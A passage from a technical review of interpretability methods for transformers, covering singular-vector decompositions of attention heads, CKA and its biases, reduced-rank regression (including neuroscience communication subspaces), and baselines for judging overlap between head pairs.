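For example, suppose a head writes two signals with equal gain, along directions 60 degrees apart, and reads them from perpendicular inputs. The decomposition gives one write direction halfway between the two signals, with a gain of 1.22, and another perpendicular to it, with a gain of 0.71. Neither direction matches a signal, so a later neuron that reads exactly along one signal would score 0.87 with one piece and 0.50 with the other. A connection that uses one meaningful direction would then look like two. When two pieces have nearly equal gains, small changes to the weights can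 also rotate their singular vectors substantially.

There are reasons to expect better alignment in trained models. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, trained a toy model that represents 20 features in 10 dimensions. Features here are directions that stand for properties of the input. The model's single attention head had to attend when one feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the QK matrix had one large gain, and its singular vectors matched those two features. The other features became perpendicular to them. In a larger version, the head learned 20 such pairs, each with its own pair of singular vectors.

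The researchers also proved when to expect this. For a head that responds to a single pair of features, the top query-side singular vector of the trained QK matrix is proportional to

$$(XX^\top)^{-1}x_1$$

where $x_1$ is the relevant query feature and the columns of $X$ are all the features that can appear in the query token. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $XX^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the singular vector points exactly along $x_1$. Uneven features tilt it away. In the toy model, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75 even when the unevenness approached the highest level estimated for GPT-2. At a cosine of 0.75, the singular vector captures about 56 percent of the feature's squared length.

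The features in real models are not known in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular vectors match them. If they do, a few singular vectors should account for most of a head's attention to a particular token. In the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M, one to four were typically enough. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the gains removed this concentration, so it was not due to a few large gains alone. The largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest gains.

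This is good evidence that singular vectors are more useful than arbitrary directions for studying attention. But the theory and experiments concern QK matrices, whereas Merullo and colleagues decomposed the writers' OV matrices. The results therefore support splitting the reader more directly than the writer.

### Keeping only the directions a task needs

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested singular directions in GPT-2 small without first choosing pairs of heads. They decomposed the QK, OV and MLP matrices, including biases, and multiplied each direction's singular value by a mask value between 0 and 1. They trained the masks to reproduce the original model's predictions on a task while keeping as few directions as possible.

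On IOI, the masks kept about 9 percent of the directions, and accuracy was 0.70, against 0.79 for the full model. On a task that involves predicting the right pronoun, they kept about 3 percent, and accuracy was 0.75, against 0.77. The selected directions reproduced the model's predictions much better than random directions or the directions with the highest gains did.

In the pronoun task, the top OV direction of head 11.7 is strong but unnecessary. It has a gain of 22 and promotes words such as "her" and "herself", but it was about equally active whether the sentence called for "he" or "she", so it could not help predict the right pronoun. Its mask value was close to zero. A direction in head 10.9 has less than half the gain, but its activity differed greatly between the two kinds of sentence, and the mask kept it.

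A direction with a mask near zero can still be active. In a task where the model must complete a year later than one given earlier, one direction in head 9.1 gave its highest score to the relevant year in 91 percent of prompts, yet its mask value was almost zero. Other directions in the same head have much the same function. Masks show which directions are enough for a task, but they can leave out redundant ones that the model also uses.

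To test whether the pronoun directions affect the output, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activity along these directions with the average for the opposite gender, and sometimes amplified the change.

| Amplification | "He" predictions changed to "she" | "She" predictions changed to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2× | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5× | 100% | 100% |

At natural strength, the intervention worked well in only one direction. The full reversals at higher amplification show that the singular directions can control the output, but not that they normally determine it alone. The researchers added the change to the final residual stream, after all the heads had run, so the experiment tests a direct effect on the prediction, not communication between heads. They acknowledge that they have no formal reason to assume that singular directions match the model's causal steps, and that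 their masks can only scale these directions, not rotate them.

### Giving directions a meaning

Researchers have also checked whether singular directions respond to recognisable concepts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* reports that most of the signals behind attention decisions used just one singular direction. For each signal, a language model wrote a short description based on the texts that activated it most. A judge model then tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63 percent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B.

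*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labelled the top three singular directions of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. One head had a pair of query and key directions that responded to holidays and seasonal events. It attended strongly from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", and setting that pair's gain to zero weakened this attention. The same head had other directions related to places, which suggests that heads can have several unrelated functions. Similarly, *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) found that different singular vectors of one head in CLIP, a model that relates images to text, represented different letters.

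Cho and colleagues point out that automatic labelling can produce plausible descriptions even for random directions, so they do not treat high scores as proof that singular vectors are meaningful. Many of their directions scored zero, either because they represent something too abstract for the labelling method or because they have no single meaning. A concept may also be spread over several directions. The percentages for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B come from comparing top-activating texts with random texts. A stricter test would apply the same labelling process to randomly rotated directions from the same heads and count how many pass.

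## Comparing activations with CKA and regression

The overlap scores described so far use a model's weights, so they measure what one component could send to another, not what it sends on real text. Researchers can also record the activations of two components on many inputs and compare them. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is one of the most popular ways to do this, but it measures similarity, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for communication. Reduced-rank regression, which neuroscientists use to study how brain areas interact, comes closer to measuring communication because it treats one component as the source and the other as the target.

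### Computing CKA

Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each dimension of the first component's activations. Let $Y$ contain the second component's activations on the same inputs, in the same order. The two matrices can have different numbers of columns. Linear CKA, the usual version, takes three steps:

1. Subtract each column's average from that column.
2. Compute $X^\top Y$, whose entries measure how each dimension of the first component varies with each dimension of the second.
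3. Take the squared Frobenius norm of this product and divide by the norms of $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. It is also the cosine of the angle between $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ when each is written out as one long vector. These matrices list the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, so CKA is high when pairs of inputs that are similar in the first component are also similar in the second.

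Suppose the first component has a single activation, which is 1, 1, −1 and −1 on four inputs. The second component has two activations, one with these same values and an uncorrelated one with values 1, −1, 1 and −1. The CKA between the components is 0.71. Doubling the shared activation in the second component raises it to 0.97, while doubling the uncorrelated one instead lowers it to 0.24.

Principal components explain this sensitivity to size. They are perpendicular directions in a set of activations, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Write $\lambda_i$ for the variance of the first component's activations along their $i$-th principal component and $\mu_j$ for the second's along their $j$-th. The singular value decompositions of the centred matrices are

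$$X = \sum_i \sqrt{(n-1)\lambda_i}\;u_i v_i^\top, \qquad Y = \sum_j \sqrt{(n-1)\mu_j}\;w_j z_j^\top$$

where $v_i$ and $z_j$ are directions in activation space, and $u_i$ and $w_j$ are patterns across the $n$ inputs. All of them have length 1. Multiplying gives

$$X^\top Y = (n-1)\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{\lambda_i\mu_j}\,(u_i^\top w_j)\;v_i z_j^\top$$

Because the patterns are centred, $u_i^\top w_j$ is the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between the two principal components across inputs. The factors of $n-1$ cancel, which leaves

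$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\rho_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

This formula resembles the weighted-cosine identity for composition scores, with variances in place of squared gains, and correlations between patterns across inputs in place of cosines between directions in the residual stream. The directions $v_i$ and $z_j$ do not appear in it, so two heads that write into perpendicular subspaces can have a CKA of 1, as they can when the same formula is applied to weights. The formula is also symmetric, so it cannot show which of two components influences the other.

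### Where similarity and dependence part ways

Suppose two layers share one principal component with a variance of 100, and each also has ten components with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to the other layer. The numerator is $100 \times 100$, or 10,000. Each layer's squared variances add up to 10,010, so the denominator is 10,010 and CKA is 0.999. The layers look almost identical even though ten of the eleven components in each are unrelated to the other layer. If the shared component only reflects, say, a token's position in the text, the score barely depends on anything else the layers represent.

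Suppose a writer's activation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and a reader copies one of them exactly. The numerator is 1 and the denominator is $\sqrt{100}$, so CKA is 0.1, even though the writer completely determines the reader's activation. A reader that copies $k$ of $D$ such coordinates scores $\sqrt{k/D}$. Under the same assumptions, a head that perfectly copied 64 dimensions of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream would score only 0.29.

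The score falls further if the copied coordinate has little variance compared with the reader's other inputs. If one of the other 99 potential inputs had a variance of 100 instead of 1, CKA would be about 0.01. CKA can therefore easily miss a component that passes an important signal with low variance.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so CKA between neighbouring states of the stream is also high, whatever the components in between do. Suppose a layer adds pure noise whose variance in every dimension is a tenth of the stream's. CKA between the stream before and after the layer is still $1/1.1$, or about 0.91. Comparing the vectors that individual components add avoids this problem but not the others.

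CKA can also fail to track how well a network performs. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) used a learned linear map to join the early layers of one image-recognition network to the later layers of another. Training the map improved the combined network, but CKA between the mapped activations and the original activations that these replaced fell.

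In another experiment, they joined a network to itself and trained the connecting map to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 with accuracy essentially unchanged. For comparison, the matched layers of separately trained networks of a similar type averaged 0.92. CKA can also stay high when a change would disrupt the network. If a layer's activations are rotated at random, the CKA between the original and rotated activations is 1, but the next layer depends on fixed directions, so its input would usually be unusable. The networks in these experiments are small and old by current standards, but the argument about rotation also applies to transformers.

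### Too few inputs and a few extreme ones

Even random activations get high CKA scores if there are few inputs and many dimensions. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for unrelated random data. For two components with $d$ dimensions each, it reduces to

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{d + n + 1}$$

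With 768 dimensions, the chance score is about 0.88 for 100 inputs, 0.43 for 1,000 and 0.07 for 10,000. The formula is only a rough guide, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance score. But the formula shows why a CKA of 0.5 may be meaningless unless we know how many inputs produced it.

Murphy and colleagues found the same problem in brain recordings. They used CKA to compare two image-recognition networks with brain scans (fMRI) of people viewing 720 images and magnetic recordings (MEG) of people viewing 1,854 images. They then shuffled the brain data so that each image was paired with the response to a different one. This should have sharply lowered the scores if CKA was measuring a shared response to the images, but the fMRI scores fell only slightly and the MEG scores did not fall at all.

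The bias comes from the diagonals of the tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which contain each input's dot product with itself. These entries are large in any high-dimensional space, so the two tables resemble each other even if nothing else matches. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero. Writing $K$ and $L$ for the resulting tables, computed without centring, and $\mathbf{1}$ for a vector of ones, it replaces the numerator of CKA with

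$$h(K, L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\text{tr}(KL) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top K\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top L\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top KL\,\mathbf{1}\right]$$

and divides by $\sqrt{h(K,K)\,h(L,L)}$. The second and third terms take care of the centring. With this version, Murphy and colleagues got scores of about zero for random and shuffled data. A small positive alignment with the networks remained for the scans, but none for the magnetic recordings. Debiased scores can be slightly negative, which simply means that there is no more agreement than chance would produce.

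Outliers distort CKA too. Murphy and colleagues describe earlier work by Davari and others, who changed CKA at will by moving a subset of the data points, without changing how the network behaved. For example, with 1,000 inputs and two unrelated components, each with 100 dimensions of equal variance, CKA is about 0.09. If one input's activation becomes ten times as long as the others in both components, CKA rises to roughly 0.5.

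Debiasing largely removes the effect of one outlier, because most of that effect is on the diagonal. But two outliers that point in the same direction have a large dot product, and in this example they would raise even the debiased score to about 0.6, so it is worth recomputing any high score without the inputs that have the longest activations.

### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

Debiasing is specific to CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. It compares the observed score with scores for the same activations after shuffling which inputs go together:

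1. Compute the score $s$ for the real data.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$ and recompute the score. Repeat this $K$ times; they use 200.
3. Sort all $K + 1$ scores, including the real one, and find a threshold $\tau$ near the top. For a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 200 shuffles, it is the 191st lowest score.
4. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

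A raw CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.44 thus becomes 0.11. The $p$-value is one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one, all divided by $K + 1$. In tests on unrelated random data, raw scores rose with the number of dimensions per input, while calibrated scores stayed at zero.

The method also corrects for searching over layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours deeper models because they offer more chances for a high score. Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all layers at once, record the highest resulting score, and set the threshold from these maxima. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the best still inflates the result.

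In a search for connected heads among the 9,504 ordered pairs in GPT-2 small, about 475 pairs would pass a 5 percent test by chance if none were related. A threshold based on the highest score from each shuffle limits the chance of any false positives across the whole search to 5 percent.

Gröger and colleagues used the method to re-examine the claim that models converge on similar representations as they become more capable, even when some process images and others process text. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. Much of the apparent convergence came from larger models having more dimensions and more layers.

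Calibration affected a measure of shared neighbours much less. For each input, this measure finds the ten inputs with the most similar activations in each model and calculates the fraction that appear in both lists. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Its chance level is the number of neighbours divided by $n - 1$, or about 0.01 here, and does not depend on the number of dimensions. More capable models therefore agreed more on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in contrast to the "Platonic" hypothesis that models converge on one shared picture of reality.

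Shuffling requires interchangeable inputs, and the tokens of a single text are not interchangeable. Shuffling them individually destroys the similarities between nearby tokens and may set the threshold too low, so it is safer to shuffle whole texts of equal length.

The larger limitation for measuring communication is that calibrating against a shuffle only shows that two components are more similar than unrelated ones would be. Components of the same model process the same tokens, so most pairs would probably pass this test whether or not they communicate.

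### Predicting the reader from the writer

Regression replaces the symmetric comparison with a directed one: how much of the reader's activation can we predict from the writer's? For centred activations, ordinary regression looks for the matrix $B$ that makes $XB$ as close as possible to $Y$. Reduced-rank regression adds the constraint that $B$ has rank $r$, so that the prediction uses only $r$ directions of the writer's activation. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced rank regression for neural communication*, set out the calculation:

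1. Compute the ordinary least-squares solution, $B_{\text{LS}} = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y$.
2. Find the top $r$ principal components of the predictions $XB_{\text{LS}}$ and put them in the columns of a matrix $V_r$.
3. Restrict the solution to those components: $B_r = B_{\text{LS}}V_rV_r^\top$.

We can choose $r$ by fitting the model on part of the data and measuring how well it predicts the rest. Accuracy normally rises with the first few dimensions, then levels off or falls as extra dimensions start to fit noise. With limited data, a ridge penalty usually helps. It discourages large weights by adding a multiple of the identity matrix to $X^\top X$ in step 1.

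A direction's effect on the reader depends on both its gain and how much the writer's activity varies along it. The singular value decomposition of $B_{\text{LS}}$ ranks directions by gain alone. Suppose a reader amplifies one direction by a factor of 2 and another by a factor of 1, while the writer's variance is 1 along the first and 9 along the second. The directions contribute $2^2 \times 1 = 4$ and $1^2 \times 9 = 9$ to the reader's variance. A one-dimensional regression therefore keeps the second direction, while the decomposition would keep the first. The same reasoning helps explain why the strongest singular directions of a head's weights are often not the ones that carry a signal.

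Four artificial cases show how regression differs from CKA. The percentages assume unlimited data, and the last column gives the number of dimensions that the prediction uses.

| Case | CKA | Second predicted from first | First predicted from second | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared component of variance 100, ten unrelated ones each | 0.999 | 91% | 91% | 1 |
| Second copies one of the first's 100 coordinates | 0.1 | 100% | 1% | 1 |
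| Second is the 768-dimensional stream after a layer adds a little noise | 0.91 | 91% | 91% | 768 |
| Both copy the same earlier signal and do not communicate | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Regression handles the second case correctly, and the difference between predicting in each direction shows that the second component contains only a small part of the first. In the first case the percentage is still high, but the dimension count shows how narrow the relationship is. Regression fails completely in the last case, where one component predicts the other perfectly without influencing it.

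Canonical correlation analysis finds the directions in two sets of activations that correlate most strongly, even if the activations vary little along them. It would therefore not miss a faint signal, but Wu and Pillow note that it can pick out a direction that explains very little of the reader's activity. Principal component regression predicts the reader's activity from the writer's highest-variance directions, so it misses signals in the writer's other directions.

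Wu and Pillow also propose an index of whether the writer communicates through its dominant directions. Let $\Sigma_X$ be the covariance matrix of the writer's activations. The predicted variance is $\text{tr}(B^\top\Sigma_X B)$. The index compares this with the highest and lowest values it could reach if we rotated the reading directions but kept their gains:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

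Suppose the writer has variances of 9 and 1 along two directions, and the reader picks up only the second, with a gain of 1. The actual and lowest values are then both 1 and the highest is 9, so the index is 0. A low index with accurate prediction suggests that the signal travels along directions that CKA would largely ignore.

When the reader is an attention head, its queries, keys and values are better targets than its output. In the induction circuit, for example, the previous-token head writes at "sat", but the induction head's output appears later, at the second "cat". Comparing their outputs position by position would therefore miss the connection.

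### Communication subspaces in the brain

The best-known use of reduced-rank regression to study communication is in neuroscience. Semedo (2018), in *Inter-area communication in the brain*, examined two areas of the visual cortex: V1, which receives visual signals first, and V2, which receives much of V1's output. The study, published in *Neuron* in 2019, introduced the communication subspace, a small set of activity patterns in one area that predict activity in another. Patterns outside this subspace are private, meaning the source area can produce them without any visible effect on the target.

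The recordings came from three anaesthetised macaques that were shown moving stripes at eight orientations, 400 times each. Five recording sessions with eight orientations gave 40 data sets. Semedo counted each neuron's spikes in 100-millisecond intervals and subtracted the neuron's average count for the same stimulus and interval, which left only the fluctuations from one presentation to the next.

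A low-dimensional link between V1 and V2 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Semedo therefore set aside some V1 neurons as a second target, matched to the V2 neurons in number and average firing rate, and used the activity of the remaining V1 neurons to predict the activity of both groups.

| | Other V1 neurons | V2 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Variance predicted from V1 | 12.9% | 15.2% |
| Dimensions needed for prediction | 3.5 | 2.2 |
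| Dimensions of the target's own activity | 3.7 | 5.0 |

V1 activity predicted V2 neurons and other V1 neurons about equally well, but predicting V2 took fewer dimensions. V2's activity had more dimensions than that of the other V1 neurons, so simpler activity in V2 does not explain the difference. The patterns that dominated V1's activity were not the ones that best predicted V2, so a measure weighted by variance, such as CKA, would have given most weight to the wrong patterns.

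Two simulations by Semedo suggest that the predicted percentages, which look low, are about as high as one could expect. Random variation in spiking accounted for much of the unexplained activity. Recording only a fraction of the relevant neurons could also explain the low percentages. When 5,000 neurons drove the target without noise, 100 of them predicted just 11 percent of its variance. A transformer does not have this problem because researchers can record every component exactly.

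The number of dimensions is less certain than the contrast between the areas. With 100 presentations per stimulus instead of 400, Semedo could detect only one dimension for either target. When Wu and Pillow reanalysed one recording of 111 V1 neurons and 37 V2 neurons, ordinary reduced-rank regression performed best with three or four dimensions, but with a ridge penalty, accuracy kept improving up to seven. An estimated rank is therefore closer to a lower limit on the number of channels than to an exact count.

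The measured number of shared dimensions also depends on the range of inputs. Semedo analysed each orientation separately, and Wu and Pillow point out that communication may be low-dimensional for each stimulus yet high-dimensional across all of them. Similarly, two heads in a language model could appear to share one or two dimensions on IOI sentences but many more on varied text.

### Prediction from a common cause

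Wu and Pillow consider the term "communication subspace" misleading, because regression finds statistical relationships, not the flow of signals. A third area could drive both V1 and V2, or V2 could send signals back to V1. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* uses "interaction subspaces" instead. According to *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model*, about 95 percent of the connections into V2 come from local projections, which makes a strong influence from other areas less likely. But unrecorded neurons within V1 could still drive both the recorded V1 neurons and V2.

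In a transformer, we can write down exactly how a common cause enters the regression. As before, split the stream at position $j$ into the writer's contribution $p_j$ and everything else, $b_j$. Leaving aside normalisation and biases, the reader's key is

$$k_j = W_K^\top p_j + W_K^\top b_j$$

Only the first term is the direct connection. But $b_j$ usually correlates with $p_j$, because other components respond to the same text. If $Mp_j$ is the best linear prediction of $b_j$ from the writer's contribution, regression predicts the key as

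$$k_j \approx W_K^\top(I + M)\,p_j$$

The term with $M$ includes both real but indirect influence, where the writer affects the reader through another component, and signals that reached the reader by a route that doesn't involve the writer. The prediction can be perfect even if $W_K^\top p_j$ is always zero, so that no direct connection exists.

Redundant circuits make this likely in practice. Several duplicate-token and induction heads in the IOI circuit carry much the same signal, so the output of any one of them could help predict an inhibition head's values, even if the inhibition head received the signal only from the others.

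Semedo reduced this problem by subtracting the average response to each stimulus, so that the stimulus itself could not be the common cause. As a check, Semedo also shuffled the presentations while keeping the timing within each one, and could no longer predict V2. The same subtraction would leave nothing to analyse in a transformer, because the model produces the same activations every time it processes the same text. Researchers can instead subtract the average for each token and position, but components can still respond to the same grammar, topic or repeated name.

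The direction of influence is easier to establish in transformers because a later layer cannot affect an earlier one while the model processes a fixed text. Controlling for other sources is harder. If we add every other contribution to the residual stream as a predictor, common causes no longer distort the estimate, but with enough data the regression only recovers $W_K$, which we already know.

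## Telling specific overlap from directions that everything shares

Two components' activations can be correlated because both respond to the same text. Similarly, their weights can overlap because both use directions that nearly every component uses. This overlap is real, but it doesn't show a link specific to the pair. To interpret a score, we need to know how much overlap the shared directions would produce by themselves.

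### Where shared directions come from

Researchers first noticed anisotropy in word embeddings. As *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) recounts, Mu and Viswanath found in 2018 that trained word vectors have a large common mean and a few dominant principal components, which reflect word frequency rather than meaning. Removing both made the vectors more useful for other tasks. *Kronecker Embeddings* also compares six recent large models and finds that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, is about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

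Researchers still debate what causes anisotropy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) lists several candidates, including uneven word frequencies and the attention mechanism. Its experiments show that training updates are unusually large along a few directions that also dominate the activations, which might explain why many components use the same directions. The paper also notes that researchers no longer see anisotropy as purely harmful, since concentrating on a few dimensions may help a model generalise.

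In a transformer, the simplest shared direction is the average residual stream vector. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, measured it in Phi-2, a 32-layer model with 2.7 billion parameters. From layer 2 to layer 28, the average vector was 33 to 44 percent as long as a typical stream vector. It builds up from small contributions by many components. Up to layer 27, the average output of every attention and MLP block points partly along the mean found deep in the network, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.77, so the contributions add up.

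A few coordinates with extreme values are another source of shared directions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these values in the Llama and Qwen model families. One or two early blocks write them at a few tokens, they stay in the residual stream through the middle layers, and late blocks cancel them by writing the opposite values. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks counting attention and MLP separately, block 4 adds them and block 62 removes them. The blocks in between typically contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to these coordinates. The extreme values can therefore dominate a comparison of activations across most of the network, even though only a few blocks have output weights that produce them.

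Attention blocks also leave part of the stream nearly unused. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60 percent of the available dimensions, compared with about 90 percent for MLP outputs and the stream itself. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39 percent of the attention output's dimensions were enough to recover 99 percent of its contribution to the model's predictions. They attribute much of the low rank to the output matrix, where the subspaces of different heads overlap.

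This last source has a fairly mild effect on overlap scores. If all heads in GPT-2 small were confined to the same 60 percent of the stream but were otherwise random, the expected squared composition score would rise from 1/768 to 1/461, a factor of 1.7. A single direction that many components use heavily can raise the score far more.

### How one common direction inflates a score

Suppose a writer and a reader in a 768-dimensional stream each put 30 percent of their squared weight on one common direction $v$. The rest of their weight lies on random directions perpendicular to $v$. By the weighted-cosine identity, their squared composition score averages

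$$C^2 = 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 1 + \frac{0.7 \times 0.7}{767} \approx 0.091$$

This is 70 times the chance level of 1/768. The score itself is 0.30, compared with 0.036 for random directions, and nearly all of it comes from $v$.

Replacing the reader's matrix $R$ with $R(I - vv^\top)$ and the writer's matrix $W$ with $(I - vv^\top)W$ removes the common direction $v$. The squared score then falls to 1/767, the chance level for the remaining dimensions. The new score must use the norms of the new matrices in its denominator. With the old norms, the squared score would be 0.0006, and the pair would wrongly seem to overlap less than chance.

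Even if each component puts only 3.6 percent of its squared weight on $v$, the squared score is almost twice the chance level.

The projection kernel is less sensitive because it ignores gain, so one shared direction can add at most 1 to it. If two 64-dimensional subspaces both contain $v$ and are otherwise random, their kernel averages 6.17 instead of 5.33. That is still almost eight standard deviations above chance, because the kernel varies little across pairs of random subspaces.

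The score would be the same if these were the only two components in the model that used $v$, and $v$ would then be a good candidate for a private channel. We can tell which case applies only by looking at the other components. The table shows what we would expect for the example pair under each of five baselines if most other heads also put 30 percent of their squared weight on $v$.

| Baseline | Expected squared score | The pair's score of 0.091 looks |
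|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | 0.0013 | Extreme |
| Untrained copy of the model | 0.0013 | Extreme |
| Comparable trained pairs | 0.091 | Ordinary |
| Random matrices with matching covariance | about 0.09 | Ordinary |
| Removal of the common direction | 0.0013 | Ordinary, because it also falls to 0.0013 |

### Random rotations and untrained models

The random-rotation baseline keeps the gains of both components but turns one of them at random in the stream, which gives the chance level of $1/d$ used so far. Wang also gives the exact variance. In terms of the gain shares $p_k$ and $q_\ell$, it is

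$$\text{Var}(C^2) = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac{1}{d}\right)\left(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2 - \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

The sums are larger for components with concentrated gains, so the formula gives their chance scores a wider spread. A pair's $z$-score is its squared score minus $1/d$, divided by the square root of this variance. For the example pair, with the other 70 percent spread evenly over 63 directions, the $z$-score is about 500. The test correctly rules out random orientation for the two components, but it doesn't show whether other components have the same orientation.

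Wang computed $z$-scores for all head pairs in seven models and found that few pairs are randomly oriented. The table gives the share of pairs at least two standard deviations above or below chance in GPT-2 small and in the largest model.

| Route | GPT-2 small, above | GPT-2 small, below | Pythia-6.9B, above | Pythia-6.9B, below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 55% | 34% | 84% | 4% |
| Queries | 61% | 27% | 50% | 10% |
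| Values | 25% | 65% | 31% | 50% |

Averaged over the three routes, 70 to 89 percent of each model's head pairs differ from chance by more than two standard deviations. In GPT-2 small, 47 percent are above chance by that margin, so selecting connections with the rotation baseline would keep almost half of all possible ones.

Wang calls a pair *avoidant* if its score is at least two standard deviations below chance. In such a pair, the writer's main directions are closer to perpendicular to the reader's than random directions would be. Heads can be avoidant because their chance scores vary so little. For one pair that Wang examined, perfectly perpendicular subspaces would have a $z$-score of −36. Two neurons can't be avoidant, since even perpendicular vectors are only 0.7 standard deviations below chance.

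Shared directions can also produce low scores. Suppose writers tend to put 30 percent of their squared weight on one set of ten directions, while readers tend to put 30 percent on a perpendicular set. If the remaining weight is spread randomly over 54 directions, a typical pair scores about 3.6 standard deviations below chance, even though the low score reflects nothing specific to those two heads. Wang describes the many avoidant pairs on the value route as "active suppression" and leaves the reason open, but that term may suggest too much, since shared directions could also explain the low scores.

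The avoidant pairs in GPT-2 small cluster by layer, which fits this explanation. For example, the heads of layer 0 avoid those of layers 1 to 7, and the heads of layers 7 to 11 avoid one another. The heads group similarly in how they read the matrix of position vectors. Those of layers 1 and 2 read it strongly, and almost all others avoid it.

The next baseline is an untrained copy of the model. It adds very little for weight-based scores, because random initial weights are already randomly oriented. In Wang's untrained models, only 2 to 3 percent of head pairs scored more than two standard deviations above chance, and about as many scored that far below. The comparison does show that training produces both the strong scores and the avoidance.

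An untrained copy is much more informative for activations, which can be anisotropic before any training. In Tuomi's untrained copy of Phi-2, the mean of the stream vectors was 54 to 78 percent as long as a typical stream vector, a larger share than in the trained model. A high CKA between two layers could therefore come from the architecture alone. An overlap larger than the untrained copy's isn't necessarily specific to a pair, because training can give many components the same direction.

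### Comparing a pair with its peers

A stronger baseline uses other pairs from the same trained model. Wang groups pairs by route and by the distance between their layers. For example, one group contains all key connections whose writer is three layers before the reader. Distance matters because the stream's geometry changes with depth, so nearby components tend to have more in common than distant ones.

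Each group has its own typical score and spread. Wang measures the spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their own median:

$$z = \frac{C - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the scores follow a bell curve. If a group has a median of 0.040 and a MAD of 0.008, a pair that scores 0.080 is about 3.4 robust standard deviations above the median.

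Medians are necessary here because the strongest connections would otherwise distort the baseline used to find them. When Wang used the mean and standard deviation instead, the estimated spread grew up to fivefold and 61 percent of the selected connections were no longer selected. Replacing the MAD with another robust measure of spread barely changed the selection.

GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible connections between heads, three for each of its 9,504 ordered pairs. If every connection were typical of its group, a 5 percent significance test would still select about 1,426 of them. Wang therefore controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the connections selected. The procedure, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, has three steps:

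1. Convert each $z$-score into a $p$-value, the probability that a typical pair would score at least as high.
2. Sort the $m$ $p$-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest $p$-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and select the first $k$ connections.

Among 1,000 typical pairs, about one would have a $p$-value below 0.001. If 20 pairs do, roughly one of them is a false positive, a rate of 5 percent. If only two do, one of them may be false, and the procedure requires a stricter threshold.

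Wang applies this to each route separately and selects 1,051 connections, or 3.7 percent of the candidates. About 50 of them are expected to be false positives. In effect, a connection has to score roughly three robust standard deviations above its group's median. In Pythia-6.9B, the same method selects 115,793 of 1,523,712 candidates, or 7.6 percent.

These figures depend on the assumption that most pairs in a group are not specially connected and that their scores roughly follow a bell curve. Wang doesn't select connections from the token embedding to the heads because nearly every head reads the embedding, which leaves no unconnected majority to compare with. A "false discovery" here is a pair that is no more connected than is typical for its group, so the 5 percent figure doesn't mean that 95 percent of the selected pairs pass information to each other on real text.

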